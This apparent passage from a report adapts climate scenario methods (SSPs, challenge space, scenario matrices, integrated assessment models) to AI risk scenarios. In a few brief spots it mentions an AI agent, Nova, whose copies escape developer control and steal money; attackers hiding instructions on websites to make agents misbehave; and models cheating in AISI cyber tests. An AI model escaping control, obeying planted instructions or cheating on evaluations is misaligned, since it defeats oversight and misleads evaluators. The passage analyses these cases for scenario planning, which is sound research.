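With indicators for both axes, a scenario team can give each storyline a position in the challenge space. The team can write its storylines first and rate them afterwards, or it can pick a corner of the chart and look for causes that would lead there. O'Neill and colleagues call these the forward and inverse approaches. They chose to begin with the inverse approach but consider the two complementary, because a team that starts from a corner still has to build a coherent world out of causes.

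A team that works forward may write five good stories and then find that they all sit in the same part of the chart. Working inversely will fill every corner, but the team may rely on causes that matter less than it thinks. Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. For instance, it is hard to guess whether adaptation would be easier or harder in a more urban world, because floods and heat waves threaten cities while drought threatens farming regions.

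### Searching a large set of model runs

In *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis*, Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues (2014) reduced this guesswork by running a model of the world's economy and energy use many times, then tracing the results back to their causes.

The researchers gave each likely driving force two or three settings. Three population projections, three speeds at which poorer countries catch up in productivity, and two settings each for capital markets, energy saving, fossil fuel supply and low-carbon technology make 144 combinations. One run failed, leaving 143. The model could not represent inequality within countries, so they added it afterwards in two versions, with the poorest fifth's share of income either growing or shrinking by a third by 2090. This gave 286 scenarios.

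They measured challenges to mitigation by total carbon dioxide emissions from 2011 to 2090 without climate policy, and challenges to adaptation by the income of the poorest fifth in a selection of developing countries. They set two cut-offs on each axis, dividing the scenarios into equal thirds, and marked out a region for each of the five SSPs.

An algorithm then searched for short lists of settings that identify each region. A good list has high coverage, meaning that most scenarios in the region fit it, and high density, meaning that most scenarios that fit it are in the region. For the SSP4 region, where only adaptation is hard, the list was rising inequality, slow catch-up by poorer countries and low energy use. Its coverage and density were both about 90%.

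Those three driving forces mattered most across the whole chart. Fossil fuel supply mattered surprisingly little, because scarce oil pushes people towards coal, which emits more, but it also raises prices, which makes people save energy. Rozenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of inequality is partly built in, because they used inequality to calculate the adaptation indicator.

Two of the five regions were difficult. Few scenarios resembled SSP5, where only mitigation is hard, because in this model heavy energy use raised prices enough to slow growth, especially in developing countries. For SSP2, in the centre, the best list covered only 45% of the scenarios. Moderate challenges can apparently arise in many different ways, so one storyline cannot represent them all.

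The positions also depended heavily on the indicators. The researchers repeated the analysis with the economic cost of reaching a fixed climate target on one axis and the share of jobs in agriculture on the other. Low-carbon technology now helped to explain all four corners, rather than only one region as before. Only 44 of the 286 scenarios fell in the same region both times. A scenario's position therefore depends partly on how it is measured, and a different economic model might have moved the scenarios again.

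### Five AI storylines on the chart

No published set of AI scenarios appears to use both the mitigation and adaptation axes. The closest work found, the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), covers only adaptation. It sets out indicators for measuring how well a country can cope with the effects of advanced AI, but it assesses countries at a single point in time and does not describe how they might develop. The paper calls the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment.

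Other researchers are adding digital technology to the climate scenarios. In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues use statistical models based on historical evidence from 62 countries to project how far digital technology would reshape society in each SSP. The scenarios' axes still measure the challenges of climate change.

The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) can illustrate how to place AI storylines in the challenge space. The scores below are illustrative and are not CFG's. They concern one risk, the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile groups, and cover each storyline up to the point where its two endings split. A score of 0 means a condition makes the response fairly easy, 1 means the story is mixed or unclear, and 2 means the condition makes the response hard.

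| Scenario | AI speeds up AI research | Powerful models spread | States compete | Mitigation total | Weak defences | Slow authorities | Low public trust | Adaptation total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Big AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Diplomacy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Arms race | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Take-off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

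Some of these scores are easy to justify. In the Plateau, capable models run on ordinary laptops and developers publish many of them, so models spread widely. In Big AI, investors persuade the leading open developer to keep its best models closed. Other scores are less clear. In Arms race, both governments keep their best models secret, but China steals several American ones with an insider's help, so the spread of models scores 1 rather than 0.

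Scoring adaptation takes more interpretation. Arms race gets 2 for slow authorities because American officials hide the theft and devote their agencies to retaliation. Take-off gets only 1 because intelligence agencies detect a biological attack early enough for a lockdown to contain it. The lockdown also suggests that people still obey official instructions, though there are furious protests afterward.

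The table omits alignment because the Arms race storyline describes governments neglecting safety but gives little indication of how hard alignment would have been. Finished stories are often hard to rate for this reason, since their authors usually describe what people did and may never mention how hard the alternatives were.

Counting totals of 0 to 2 as low, 3 as moderate and 4 to 6 as high gives this chart:

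| | Adaptation low | Adaptation moderate | Adaptation high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mitigation high** | – | – | Arms race, Take-off |
| **Mitigation moderate** | – | – | – |
| **Mitigation low** | Plateau | Big AI | Diplomacy |

The top-left corner, where mitigation is hard and adaptation is easy, is empty. CFG chose its scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, so it had no reason to fill that corner. The bottom-right corner contains only Diplomacy, which should not be on the chart.

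### Why Diplomacy does not count

Reference scenarios exclude new policy against the risk, but Diplomacy is largely about such policy. Before the story splits into its different endings, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. They also ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Diplomacy scores 0 for the spread of models mainly because of this agreement.

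Without the agreement, the score might be 1 or 2, which would raise the mitigation total to 3 or 4. At 4, Diplomacy would join Arms race and Take-off in the top-right corner. The chart makes misuse look easy to prevent in Diplomacy because governments in that storyline have already done much of the work of preventing it.

In the storyline, an American agency conditionally approves the release of an AI agent called Nova in September 2027. Within months, copies of Nova escape from their developer's control and steal about $140,000. The storyline could still be useful if researchers kept it up to this point as a reference version and continued it without the summit and agreement that follow. They could then add those back as a policy to test.

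### How easily the positions change

Misuse depends heavily on who can get hold of a model, so someone might reasonably count the spread of models twice in the mitigation score. The Plateau would then score 4 out of 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale of 0 to 6, and Big AI would fall to the equivalent of 1.5. The two scenarios tied under the original scoring, but now the Plateau would be moderately hard to mitigate and Big AI would be easy. Arms race would drop slightly to 4.5, and Take-off would stay at 6.

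A single judgement can have a similar effect. In Big AI, attackers hide instructions on websites to make AI agents misbehave, and nobody finds a fundamental fix, although developers' makeshift monitoring mostly works. A rater less impressed by the monitoring could give defences a 2, which would bring Big AI's adaptation total to 4 and move it into the bottom-right corner. Having several people score the storylines separately and publishing the range would let readers see which positions depend on one person's reading.

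A fixed point also can't show change over time. O'Neill and colleagues note this limit of their chart, even though the challenges in each world can grow or shrink. In the Plateau's ending "A bright winter", defences mostly hold, so the scenario stays on the left. In "Decentralised mayhem", they fail, people stop trusting digital news, and enforcement is inconsistent, so the scenario would move far to the right. By 2028, a single position for both endings would be almost meaningless.

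### Whether the challenges rise together

The scenarios other than Diplomacy run roughly from the bottom left to the top right. Four illustrative ratings are weak evidence for this pattern, but there is a good reason to expect it. Fast progress makes both mitigation and adaptation harder, because when AI speeds up AI research, regulators have less time to write rules and hospitals have less time to repair their software.

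The table above understates this effect. It leaves out time to prepare, one of the conditions for adaptation, because including it would count the speed of progress on both axes. If the Plateau scored 0 for time to prepare, Big AI 1, and Arms race and Take-off 2 each, the gap in adaptation between the Plateau and Arms race would grow from 4 points to 4.5 on the original scale. A team could therefore produce much of the diagonal through its choice of indicators and mistake it for a finding about the world.

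Climate researchers reduce this problem by keeping the hazard out of both axes. AI researchers could do the same by comparing societies that face equally capable systems arriving at the same pace, so that differences in speed would not raise both ratings together. The ratings would probably still be partly linked, because a competent government is better at both inspecting AI developers and restoring a failed power grid. The cross-impact study of the SSPs also found that the two challenges usually matched, and Rozenberg and colleagues found few scenarios like SSP5.

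At least two conditions affect the challenges to mitigation and adaptation differently. Open models, for example, make mitigation harder because misuse is harder to prevent, but they can also make adaptation easier by helping a hospital defend itself, if it has staff who can use them well.

Concentration of AI in a few companies, by contrast, makes misuse easier to prevent, but everyone else may come to depend on those companies. In "Silicon blackmail", one of Big AI's endings, American companies suspend their services across the EU during a dispute over regulation, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital infrastructure running. A European hospital might then lose its defences when it needed them.

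The axes are therefore unlikely to be independent for AI. As with the SSPs, they can still be useful if there are plausible worlds in which one challenge is much greater than the other. If a team could find such worlds only by inventing far-fetched causes, a single scale would be simpler and lose little information.

### Worlds for the missing corners

In Rozenberg and colleagues' results, 44 scenarios stayed in place under both sets of indicators. Those in the SSP1 and SSP3 corners differed mainly in energy technology and use, while those in the SSP4 and SSP5 corners differed mainly in social and economic conditions, especially how far poorer countries caught up. This suggests that varying the speed of AI progress will probably move worlds along the diagonal between the SSP1 and SSP3 corners, so a team looking for the other two corners should start by varying institutions.

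Both worlds below are invented, and both concern misuse. In the first, mitigation is hard and adaptation is easy. Training costs fall so quickly that by 2031 dozens of developers in rival countries publish models only weeks behind the best closed ones. No government will restrain its developers, because it cannot check what the others are doing. But years of ordinary ransomware have led insurers to refuse cover to organisations that take more than a week to install security updates. Hospitals regularly practise working without their computers, and public services use open models to watch their own networks. Attacks are constant, but most fail or cause only a few hours of disruption.

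A reference scenario cannot include new policies against AI risk, so this storyline uses insurers to explain why society is well prepared. Similarly, people in SSP5 cope well with climate change because of schools and infrastructure that governments built for other purposes.

In the second world, mitigation is easy and adaptation is hard. Training remains so expensive that two companies in one country build every leading model, and the best open model is three years behind. The companies' safeguards usually work, and one law could cover both companies. But water companies run software that nobody maintains, local authorities have lost their technical staff, and many people ignore official warnings. Misuse is rare, but a criminal who gets past the safeguards once can cut off a city's water for weeks.

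A licensing law for developers would be a good test of whether these worlds are useful. It would do little in the first world, where no single government can regulate most developers. In the second, it could make misuse even rarer within a year, but replacing the water companies' software would take much longer. A planner who had only Arms race and the Plateau would find it hard to see either result, because mitigation and adaptation are both hard or both fairly easy in those worlds.

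### What two axes leave out

Pereira, Morrow and colleagues (2021) argue in *From fAIrplay to climate wars* that the standard methods for building scenarios like the SSPs produce overly linear futures and avoid social and political complexity. They object in particular that widely used climate scenarios leave out how people change their behaviour in response to climate change.

To include those responses, they held a five-day workshop in 2019 with 19 participants, three of them fiction writers. The groups imagined futures in which people remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale or reflect sunlight away from the Earth. At unpredictable moments a facilitator gave them cards describing surprise events, and the groups let their stories branch where societies could respond in different ways. Four social dynamics emerged that could make the outcome better or worse: motivation to mitigate,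 moral hazard (people may cut emissions less because they expect a technical remedy later), social unrest and trust in institutions.

These dynamics are a problem for a two-axis chart because one challenge can alter the other. In the first invented world, strong defences might convince developers that they can safely release anything, which would make mitigation even harder. The opposite happens in Diplomacy, where Nova's tiny theft frightens the public enough to make an international agreement possible. Two numbers cannot represent either reaction, and averaging the scores over time would hide when the politics changed.

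The challenge space is best understood as a way to organize storylines, not a theory of how societies work. O'Neill and colleagues introduced it to guide the construction of storylines and to check afterwards that the set covers the space. They accept that many different pathways could fall in the same region, and that choosing only one for each region may appear to oversimplify. Storylines should describe the politics that the two ratings leave out, including any branches and surprises, while the ratings only help people find and compare storylines.

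This reply is convincing as long as people use the chart that way. But if a small set of storylines becomes standard, researchers may start to treat the one storyline in a corner as the only way to get there. SSP2 is a warning, since Rozenberg and colleagues found that more than half of the scenarios in that region did not fit the best description of it. They suggested a large public database of model runs from which users could pick the scenarios that matter for their own decisions. For AI, an easier safeguard would be to write at least two storylines for each corner, with different causes. If a plan worked in one and failed in the other, planners would know that its success depended on something the axes do not measure.

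## Adding levels of AI capability and assumptions about policy

The challenge space compares societies, but a planner also needs to know how severe the hazard is and what people do about it. Climate researchers add both with a second chart, the scenario matrix. Its columns are the five SSPs, and its rows are levels of radiative forcing, the trapped energy (in watts per square metre) used to label the concentration pathways. The version in *Scenarios* has seven levels and 35 cells. The cell "SSP2-4.5", for example, combines the middle-of-the-road society with forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre.

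Without new climate policy, forcing in SSP2 reaches about 6.5 watts per square metre by the end of the century. To fill the 4.5 cell in the SSP2 column, a modeller keeps the same population and schooling and adds policies, usually a price on carbon, until forcing falls far enough. Readers can then go down a column to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided in one society, or along a row to see how the same warming would affect different societies.

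Researchers have used the matrix unevenly. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 90% of 1,202 scenarios in a major IPCC database used SSP2. Impact researchers often take the climate from a single cell and vary income or population themselves. The next generation of climate scenarios has a looser structure. The seven scenarios described in Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* are named only for their emissions, although each is still based on an SSP.

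### Why reference scenarios leave out new policy

If two societies must both meet a forcing target of 4.5 watts per square metre, and the description of one already includes a carbon tax, a modeller would find that this society needs little further effort. Mitigation would look cheap there even though people were already paying for it. Leaving new climate policy out of both descriptions gives the societies comparable starting points, so the modeller can add the same target to each and compare the full costs.

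In the main model runs for 2.6 watts, the average carbon price over the century, discounted to present value, was about $9 a tonne in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5. Differences between the two societies explain only part of this gap, because different models produced the two runs and the modellers assumed that countries would start cooperating sooner in SSP1.

The rule excludes only climate policies. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *The concept of shared climate policy assumptions*, want each SSP to include policies with other aims if those policies strongly affect climate policy or are strongly affected by it. Where a policy belongs depends on its motive. A renewable energy requirement meant to reduce a country's dependence on imported fuel would be part of the SSP, but a later tightening meant to cut emissions would not. In AI scenarios, a hospital security rule written after ordinary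 ransomware attacks would be part of the description of society, while a stricter version aimed at AI-assisted attackers would be a policy to test.

Scenarios also need to account for policies already in force. Kriegler and colleagues suggest a "no new policy" package that keeps existing climate policies until they expire. An AI team could put today's chip export controls in such a package, which would make it easy to study a world without them. Climate researchers now give current policy a larger role. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) bases its medium levels of climate change on current policy.

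### What an empty cell tells a planner

Some cells stay empty because no model can produce a scenario that fits them. In *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues asked six modelling groups to limit radiative forcing to 1.9 watts per square metre, the lowest row, under each Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP). Not every group attempted every SSP.

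| Society | Models that reached 1.9 watts | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 6 of 6 | – |
| SSP2 | 4 of 6 | Uncoordinated policy until 2040, slow change in energy systems |
| SSP3 | 0 of 4 | High energy and food demand, slow technology, uncoordinated policy until 2050 |
| SSP4 | 1 of 3 | Continued deforestation, many people left out of changes in energy use |
| SSP5 | 2 of 4 | Energy-intensive lives, offset only by removing carbon from the air |

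SSP3 is the best-known case. Only one modelling group tried to limit radiative forcing to 1.9 watts per square metre under it. The other three had already failed to reach 2.6, so they could not have met the stricter target.

A model's failure to reach a target does not prove that the target is impossible. In most of these models, "infeasible" means that the software found no solution. One group instead ran 64 emission profiles for each scenario and counted the target as infeasible if none reached it. In SSP2, its model got down to 2.15 watts per square metre with a carbon tax that rose to about $1,000 a tonne. The model's cell for SSP2 is therefore empty, even though the result was close to the target. Conversely, political obstacles can block a path that is easy in a model.

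For a planner, the empty SSP3 cell mainly means that a higher carbon price is not enough. The planner could look for ways to reduce the rivalry that defines SSP3, or prepare people in that world for more warming. But the result partly comes from the policy assumptions. The modellers chose policies to fit each storyline and reinforce its challenges to mitigation, so they gave SSP3 late and patchy cooperation. The cell therefore shows the combined effect of a difficult society and weak climate policy, rather than the effect of the society alone.

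SSP4 is more surprising, because its storyline makes mitigation easy, yet a smaller share of models reached 1.9 watts from it than from SSP5. Rogelj and colleagues explain that moderate targets are easy in SSP4 because its elite can build large low-carbon projects. The strictest targets also require poorer people to change how they use energy and land, and SSP4 leaves many of them behind. With so few models, the exact ranking means little, but the explanation matters for AI. In a world with two cooperative developers, keeping dangerous models from the public might be easy for six months and very hard for ten years.

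Empty cells at the top of the matrix can mislead in a different way. Models reached 8.5 watts only in SSP5, so researchers had no standard scenario that combined extreme warming with a poor, vulnerable population. A planner who took this gap in the scenario set as reassurance could miss the worst case for adaptation.

### Candidates for the rows of an AI matrix

An AI matrix would need a scale of hazard separate from the description of society. Existing storylines often mix the two. For example, the Centre for Future Generations sorts its scenarios partly by the pace of AI progress. Separating them may be difficult because, as the Stockholm Environment Institute notes, AI could affect every driving force in the SSPs.

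A good scale would have a common unit, a causal link to harm and some protection against manipulation. The ratings below are judgements about four candidates.

| Candidate | Common unit | Link to harm | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, calculations | Weak, and changes every year | Fair |
| Length of task | Partly, hours of human work | Moderate for harms that take sustained work | Poor |
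| Share of work automated | Partly, percentage of tasks or hours | Strong for job losses, weak for misuse | Fair |
| OECD capability levels | No, nine separate scales | Moderate, and differs by ability | Fair |

**Training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest to count. But the same number of calculations produces more capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years to still cover models with that skill.

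Compute is hard to fake because it takes chips and electricity, but a developer can get around a limit on it by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, or by using more compute after training to let the model work longer on each problem. A count of training calculations would miss both methods.

**Task length** is a closer measure of what AI can do. It is the time a person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Hobbs and colleagues use it to plot their four paths for AI progress on one chart, for software tasks at an 80% success rate. They say the length of software tasks doubles every seven months at a 50% success rate, but METR's measurements up to February 2026 imply a doubling about every three months. Because these rates differ, a team using this scale would have to set the level and date of each row rather than just extend a trend.

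An hour of programming isn't the same as an hour of work in a biology laboratory, and progress on one may be weak evidence of progress on the other. The right success rate also depends on the harm. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts needs only a 1% chance of success on each to have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital that relies on AI to repair its network may need it to work nearly every time. A model could therefore be capable enough to attack a hospital even if it is too unreliable to defend one.

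Task length is also easy to distort. Developers can inflate it by training models on tasks that resemble the test, and models can inflate it by cheating, as all five did in AISI's cyber tests. If regulation applied above a certain level, a developer would have an incentive to make its model look less capable.

**Share of work automated** appeals to economists because it connects directly to jobs and growth, but it can mean either the work AI can do or the work employers actually hand over to it. Hobbs and colleagues cite a measure of what AI can do under test conditions, in which expert graders rated AI output on precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations as equal to or better than human work 47.6% of the time. How much work employers hand over depends on wages, laws and customers' trust, which belong in the columns. If a scenario team used actual automation for its rows, a cautious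 society would appear to have weaker AI than an eager one, even if both had access to the same model.

How widely AI is used at work is only weakly linked to the risk of misuse. AI could take over most bookkeeping without making it any easier to attack a power grid, and a model that almost nobody uses at work could still help a terrorist.

The OECD's capability levels cover nine abilities, each scored from 1 to 5. This detail is useful because someone studying long-running fraud could look at social interaction and memory, while someone studying dangerous robots could look at physical manipulation. But the scores have no common unit, so a step from 2 to 3 in vision can't be compared with a step from 4 to 5 in language, and an average would be hard to interpret. Keeping the nine scores separate would allow 5⁹, or almost two million, different rows. Training a model for one test probably wouldn't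 raise a broad capability level much, but assessors could disagree about which level a model had reached.

### Why AI has no equivalent of radiative forcing

Radiative forcing works as a scale largely for physical reasons. Carbon dioxide and methane trap different amounts of heat, but both effects can be measured in watts and added together. Forcing depends on the gases actually in the atmosphere, whatever governments report. A given level of forcing has much the same effect on global temperature whether rich or poor countries caused it.

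AI capabilities don't add up in this way. Nobody knows how many points of hacking skill equal a point of biological knowledge, and the answer would depend on the harm being considered. Capability also describes only how powerful each copy of a model is, while the hazard also depends on how many copies run, who controls them and what those people want. One very capable model in a guarded laboratory and a million copies of a weaker one could be equally dangerous for different reasons.

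The four candidates also involve a trade-off, because measures closer to harm depend more on how society responds. Compute comes early in the chain from development to harm, so it is fairly easy to count separately from society, but much can change before anyone gets hurt. Automation is closer to some harms, but it already depends on how society has responded. Counting successful cyberattacks would bring the scale even closer to harm, but would also make a badly defended country appear to face stronger AI.

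Climate researchers face a milder version of this choice. Even at a fixed level of forcing, models project different amounts of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues want most new climate runs to start from carbon dioxide emissions instead of concentrations, because the older method hid uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. The choice is milder for climate researchers because well-tested physics connects emissions, concentrations and warming, while nothing comparable connects an AI system's test score to a harm such as a blackout.

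A more modest solution would be a separate set of rows for each risk. For cyberattacks, a row could specify the hardest break-in, measured in days of expert work, that a widely available model completes at least 1% of the time, and the year this becomes possible. This measure combines capability with access, and the 1% threshold allows for repeated attempts. It could still be gamed and would be useless for studying job losses, but two teams could at least study the same hazard in different societies.

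### What an AI policy package would specify

Kriegler and colleagues divide a climate policy package into goals, the measures used to reach them, and limits on putting those measures into practice. When a row of the matrix already sets the goal, they leave it out of the package so that researchers can try several policies in the same cell. An AI package could follow the same design. These two are invented:

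| | National licence | International limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | The United States | 20 countries, including the United States and China |
| **When it starts** | 2028 | 2030 |
| **Threshold** | Licence for training above 10²⁶ calculations, revised yearly | No training above 10²⁷ calculations, revised yearly |
| **Verification** | Company records and outside audits | Inspections of data centres, identity checks on cloud customers |
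| **Adaptation** | National fund to repair critical software | Shared fund that also covers poorer countries |
| **Known limits** | Does not cover developers abroad | Inspectors cannot enter military sites |

Details like these can change the result as much as the main policy does. If an agreement starts in 2030, open models may already have passed its threshold. Similarly, Kriegler and colleagues warn that two cost estimates for climate policy are not comparable if one assumes a single global carbon market and the other assumes separate regional ones.

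Obstacles to policy also need to be assigned to either the description of society or the policy package. In climate research, a large informal economy that makes taxes hard to collect belongs to the description of society, while a decision to exempt some regions until 2040 belongs to the policy package. For AI, widespread chip smuggling would be part of society, and an exemption for military sites would be part of the package. Counting smuggling in both would make the policy look worse than it is.

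Some packages won't fit some societies. In the invented world with dozens of developers in rival countries, the national licence would again do little. The international limit would contradict the storyline, because its inspections require trust and access that this world lacks. If the lowest row required that no widely available model could carry out a week-long break-in, neither package would reach it. That cell would then be empty, like the SSP3 cell, which would be a reason to spend more on defences or on ways to verify an agreement without much trust.

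A team could easily build this conclusion into its assumptions by giving every difficult world a weak policy. To guard against that, it could also run the same policy package in every world, even where the package is politically unrealistic. If the package failed only in the world with dozens of developers, that world's social conditions would be the likely cause. If it succeeded everywhere, the weaker policy would have caused the original failure.

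### A framework for AI and emissions

The 2026 preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* shows how scenarios can combine AI growth and policy when the outcome has a clear unit, in this case emissions. Its framework covers the interactions between AI growth, climate policy and AI policy, and an economic and energy model estimates emissions for the resulting scenarios.

The researchers consulted 17 experts from universities, technology companies and other organisations. According to the preprint's supplement, 15 gave interviews and 12 took part in workshops and surveys. Interviewers asked how AI might affect efforts to cut emissions, which effects would matter most and when, and what the best and worst cases might look like in 2050. The researchers used the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the experts' estimates as low, middle and high values.

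The middle estimate was that AI would use 4.5% as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world used for all purposes in 2024, and 10.4% as much in 2040. The range for 2040 was wide, from 3.2% to 26.9%. Four scenarios combine these figures with other effects of AI:

| Scenario | AI electricity in 2040, relative to world use in 2024 | Cost of renewables by 2040 | Passenger travel by 2040 | Power supply for AI |
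|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Race | 26.9% | −40.2% | +80.7% | 55% grid, the rest from dedicated renewable, fossil and nuclear plants |
| AI Flop | 3.2% | −1.7% | No change | Grid |
| Climate-misaligned AI | 26.9% | −1.7% | +80.7% | 55% grid, 45% dedicated fossil plants |
| Climate-aligned AI | 3.2% | −40.2% | −16.3% | Dedicated renewable plants |

Across the scenarios, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI's effects to 1.4% below it. The possible increase is about eight times the possible reduction, even though the scenarios include large falls in the cost of clean energy.

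Two other works from 2026 also identify a risk of higher emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI growth to a well-known model of the economy and climate and reaches the conclusion in its title. MIT Sloan (2026) argues that AI's emissions come immediately, whereas any reductions from AI-led inventions are speculative and delayed. It adds that warming could still stay below 2°C with strong policy, including a meaningful carbon price.

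The four scenarios are less useful for measuring a particular policy's effect because other assumptions change with it. Both scenarios with high AI electricity use also have a large increase in travel, and the scenario with only renewable power also has low electricity use. A researcher would need another pair of scenarios, differing only in a clean-power rule, to measure how much that rule would help during an AI boom.

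The preprint does not need a scale for AI hazards because it studies emissions rather than the risks of AI itself. Electricity use is a sensible input for that purpose, since a kilowatt-hour from a given power plant causes the same emissions whatever the model uses it for. But electricity use would barely reflect the danger of an efficient model that helped someone design a pathogen.

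## Turning storylines into numbers and comparing models

A storyline contains few numbers, so researchers must supply them before they can estimate emissions or economic growth in its world. Climate researchers do this with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link systems such as the economy, energy supply and land use. AI researchers have started to build similar models, but even two models of the same future can be hard to compare.

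### From a storyline to a model run

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers put numbers on the five SSPs. Groups of five to ten experts turned the storylines into input tables, which still used words such as "low" or "fast" to describe each trend. For each SSP, other researchers made one projection of population and education and another of how many people would live in cities. Three teams of economists projected GDP, and the researchers chose the OECD's version for everyone to use. Six modelling teams then calculated energy use, land use and emissions for each SSP, first without new climate policy and then with policies to reach particular climate targets.

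*Integrated Assessment Modeling of Shared Socio-Economic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2015) set out the instructions for the modelling teams. Every team had to use the same population and GDP figures, but for energy and land use the input tables gave only a direction. In SSP5, for example, people want a lot of energy services and buy many material goods, but each team decided how much energy that meant. Teams could also add their own variations if these did not contradict the tables. All the emissions then went through the same simple climate model, so differences between climate models could not add to the disagreement between the teams' results.

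Fricko, Havlik and colleagues (2016) give an example in *The marker quantification of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathway 2*. In the SSP2 storyline, technology keeps developing much as it has in the past. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output fell by about 1.2% a year worldwide between 1971 and 2010, so they assumed a fall of about 1.3% a year for SSP2, a faster one for SSP1 and a much slower one for SSP3. The last row of the table compounds those rates over 90 years.

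| | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income in 2100, in 2005 dollars | 82,000 | 60,000 | 22,000 |
| Yearly fall in energy per dollar of output | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Energy per dollar in 2100, relative to 2010 | 21% | 31% | 84% |

Multiplying income by energy per dollar shows that, on these rounded figures, people in all three worlds use about the same amount of energy each in 2100, because poverty in SSP3 offsets its inefficiency. Most of the difference in emissions therefore has to come from other inputs, such as population and the choice of fuel, although a reader of the storylines alone might have guessed that wasteful energy use was the main problem in SSP3. Fricko and colleagues assume that SSP3 depends heavily on coal and eventually makes liquid fuels from it.

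### One marker for each storyline

Few researchers can analyse every run, so the SSP developers recommend one marker scenario for each storyline. Each marker comes from a different model: IMAGE for SSP1, MESSAGE-GLOBIOM for SSP2, AIM for SSP3, GCAM for SSP4 and REMIND-MAgPIE for SSP5. None comes from the sixth model, WITCH-GLOBIOM. The developers looked for models that could represent a storyline's distinctive features well, and for a consistent set of markers. Riahi and colleagues warn that a marker is not meant to be the average or median of the runs for its storyline.

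Comparing two markers directly is also risky, because part of the difference may come from the models, as with the carbon prices in SSP1 and SSP5.

### Separating the spread between models from the spread between storylines

In their 2017 overview, Riahi and colleagues explain that two model runs can differ because the storylines differ, because the teams chose different numbers for the same storyline, or because the models work differently. Running several storylines in one model shows how much the storylines affect the results, while running one storyline in several models shows the combined effect of the teams' choices and the models' structures.

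The emissions in this example are invented, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green world** | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| **Fossil-fuelled world** | 60 | 80 | 130 | 90 |
| **Average** | 40 | 55 | 85 | 60 |

The averages for the two storylines are 60 apart. The models' results differ by up to 20 in the green world and up to 70 in the fossil-fuelled world. To compare these effects, an analyst can square each run's distance from the overall average, which is also 60, and add up the six results to get 8,200. The difference between the storyline averages accounts for 5,400 of this, or about two-thirds, and the differences between the three model averages account for 2,100, or about a quarter. The remaining 700 arises because the models' results differ much more in the fossil-fuelled world than in the green one.

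If the marker for the green world comes from Model C and the marker for the fossil-fuelled world comes from Model A, the markers are only 20 apart, although the two worlds are at least 40 apart in every model. If the models were swapped, the markers would be 110 apart, which is more than the gap in any single model.

Missing runs cause a similar problem. If Model A had never run the fossil-fuelled world, that world's average would rise to 105 and the gap between the storylines would grow from 60 to 75, even though neither world had changed. This matters for the SSPs because six models ran SSP1 and SSP2 without new climate policy, but only five ran SSP3, four ran SSP5 and three ran SSP4. AIM, GCAM and WITCH-GLOBIOM covered all five, so comparing only those three avoids the problem but leaves a smaller sample.

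### Too few models?

Critics can fairly object that only six teams shaped the whole set. The teams volunteered, and the only entry requirement was that their models could report emissions and land use. Nobody chose them to represent the range of expert opinion. The teams behind AIM, IMAGE and MESSAGE had also produced three of the four marker scenarios in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. The models had changed a lot since then, but the same institutions' habits and judgements probably influenced both sets.

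The shared inputs reduce the effective sample further. If the GDP projections are wrong, as some economists argue, the error affects all six models, so close agreement between them would not reveal it.

Riahi and colleagues concede much of this. They say that three models for GDP and six for the rest cannot represent the full uncertainty, and that additional models would change some of the results. They also reply that the markers went through several rounds of internal and external review, and that the other runs are meant to show other ways to interpret a storyline. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, publishes all the runs in an online data explorer, where users can view the markers alone.

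The strongest reply is the public database, which lets anyone redo a comparison with a single model. But it only helps people who look beyond the markers, which exist because most people can't analyse the whole database. More models would also help, as long as they didn't all start from the same growth projections.

### GATE: from investment to growth

Epoch AI released GATE, an integrated assessment model for AI, in March 2025 (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025). It models a loop in which investment pays for computing power, which developers use to train and run AI systems. As these systems take over more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

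GATE measures computing power as effective compute, the number of calculations that chips can perform in a year, adjusted for better software. If new software does the same job with half the calculations, effective compute doubles. It changes according to

$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - \delta C + I H S,$$

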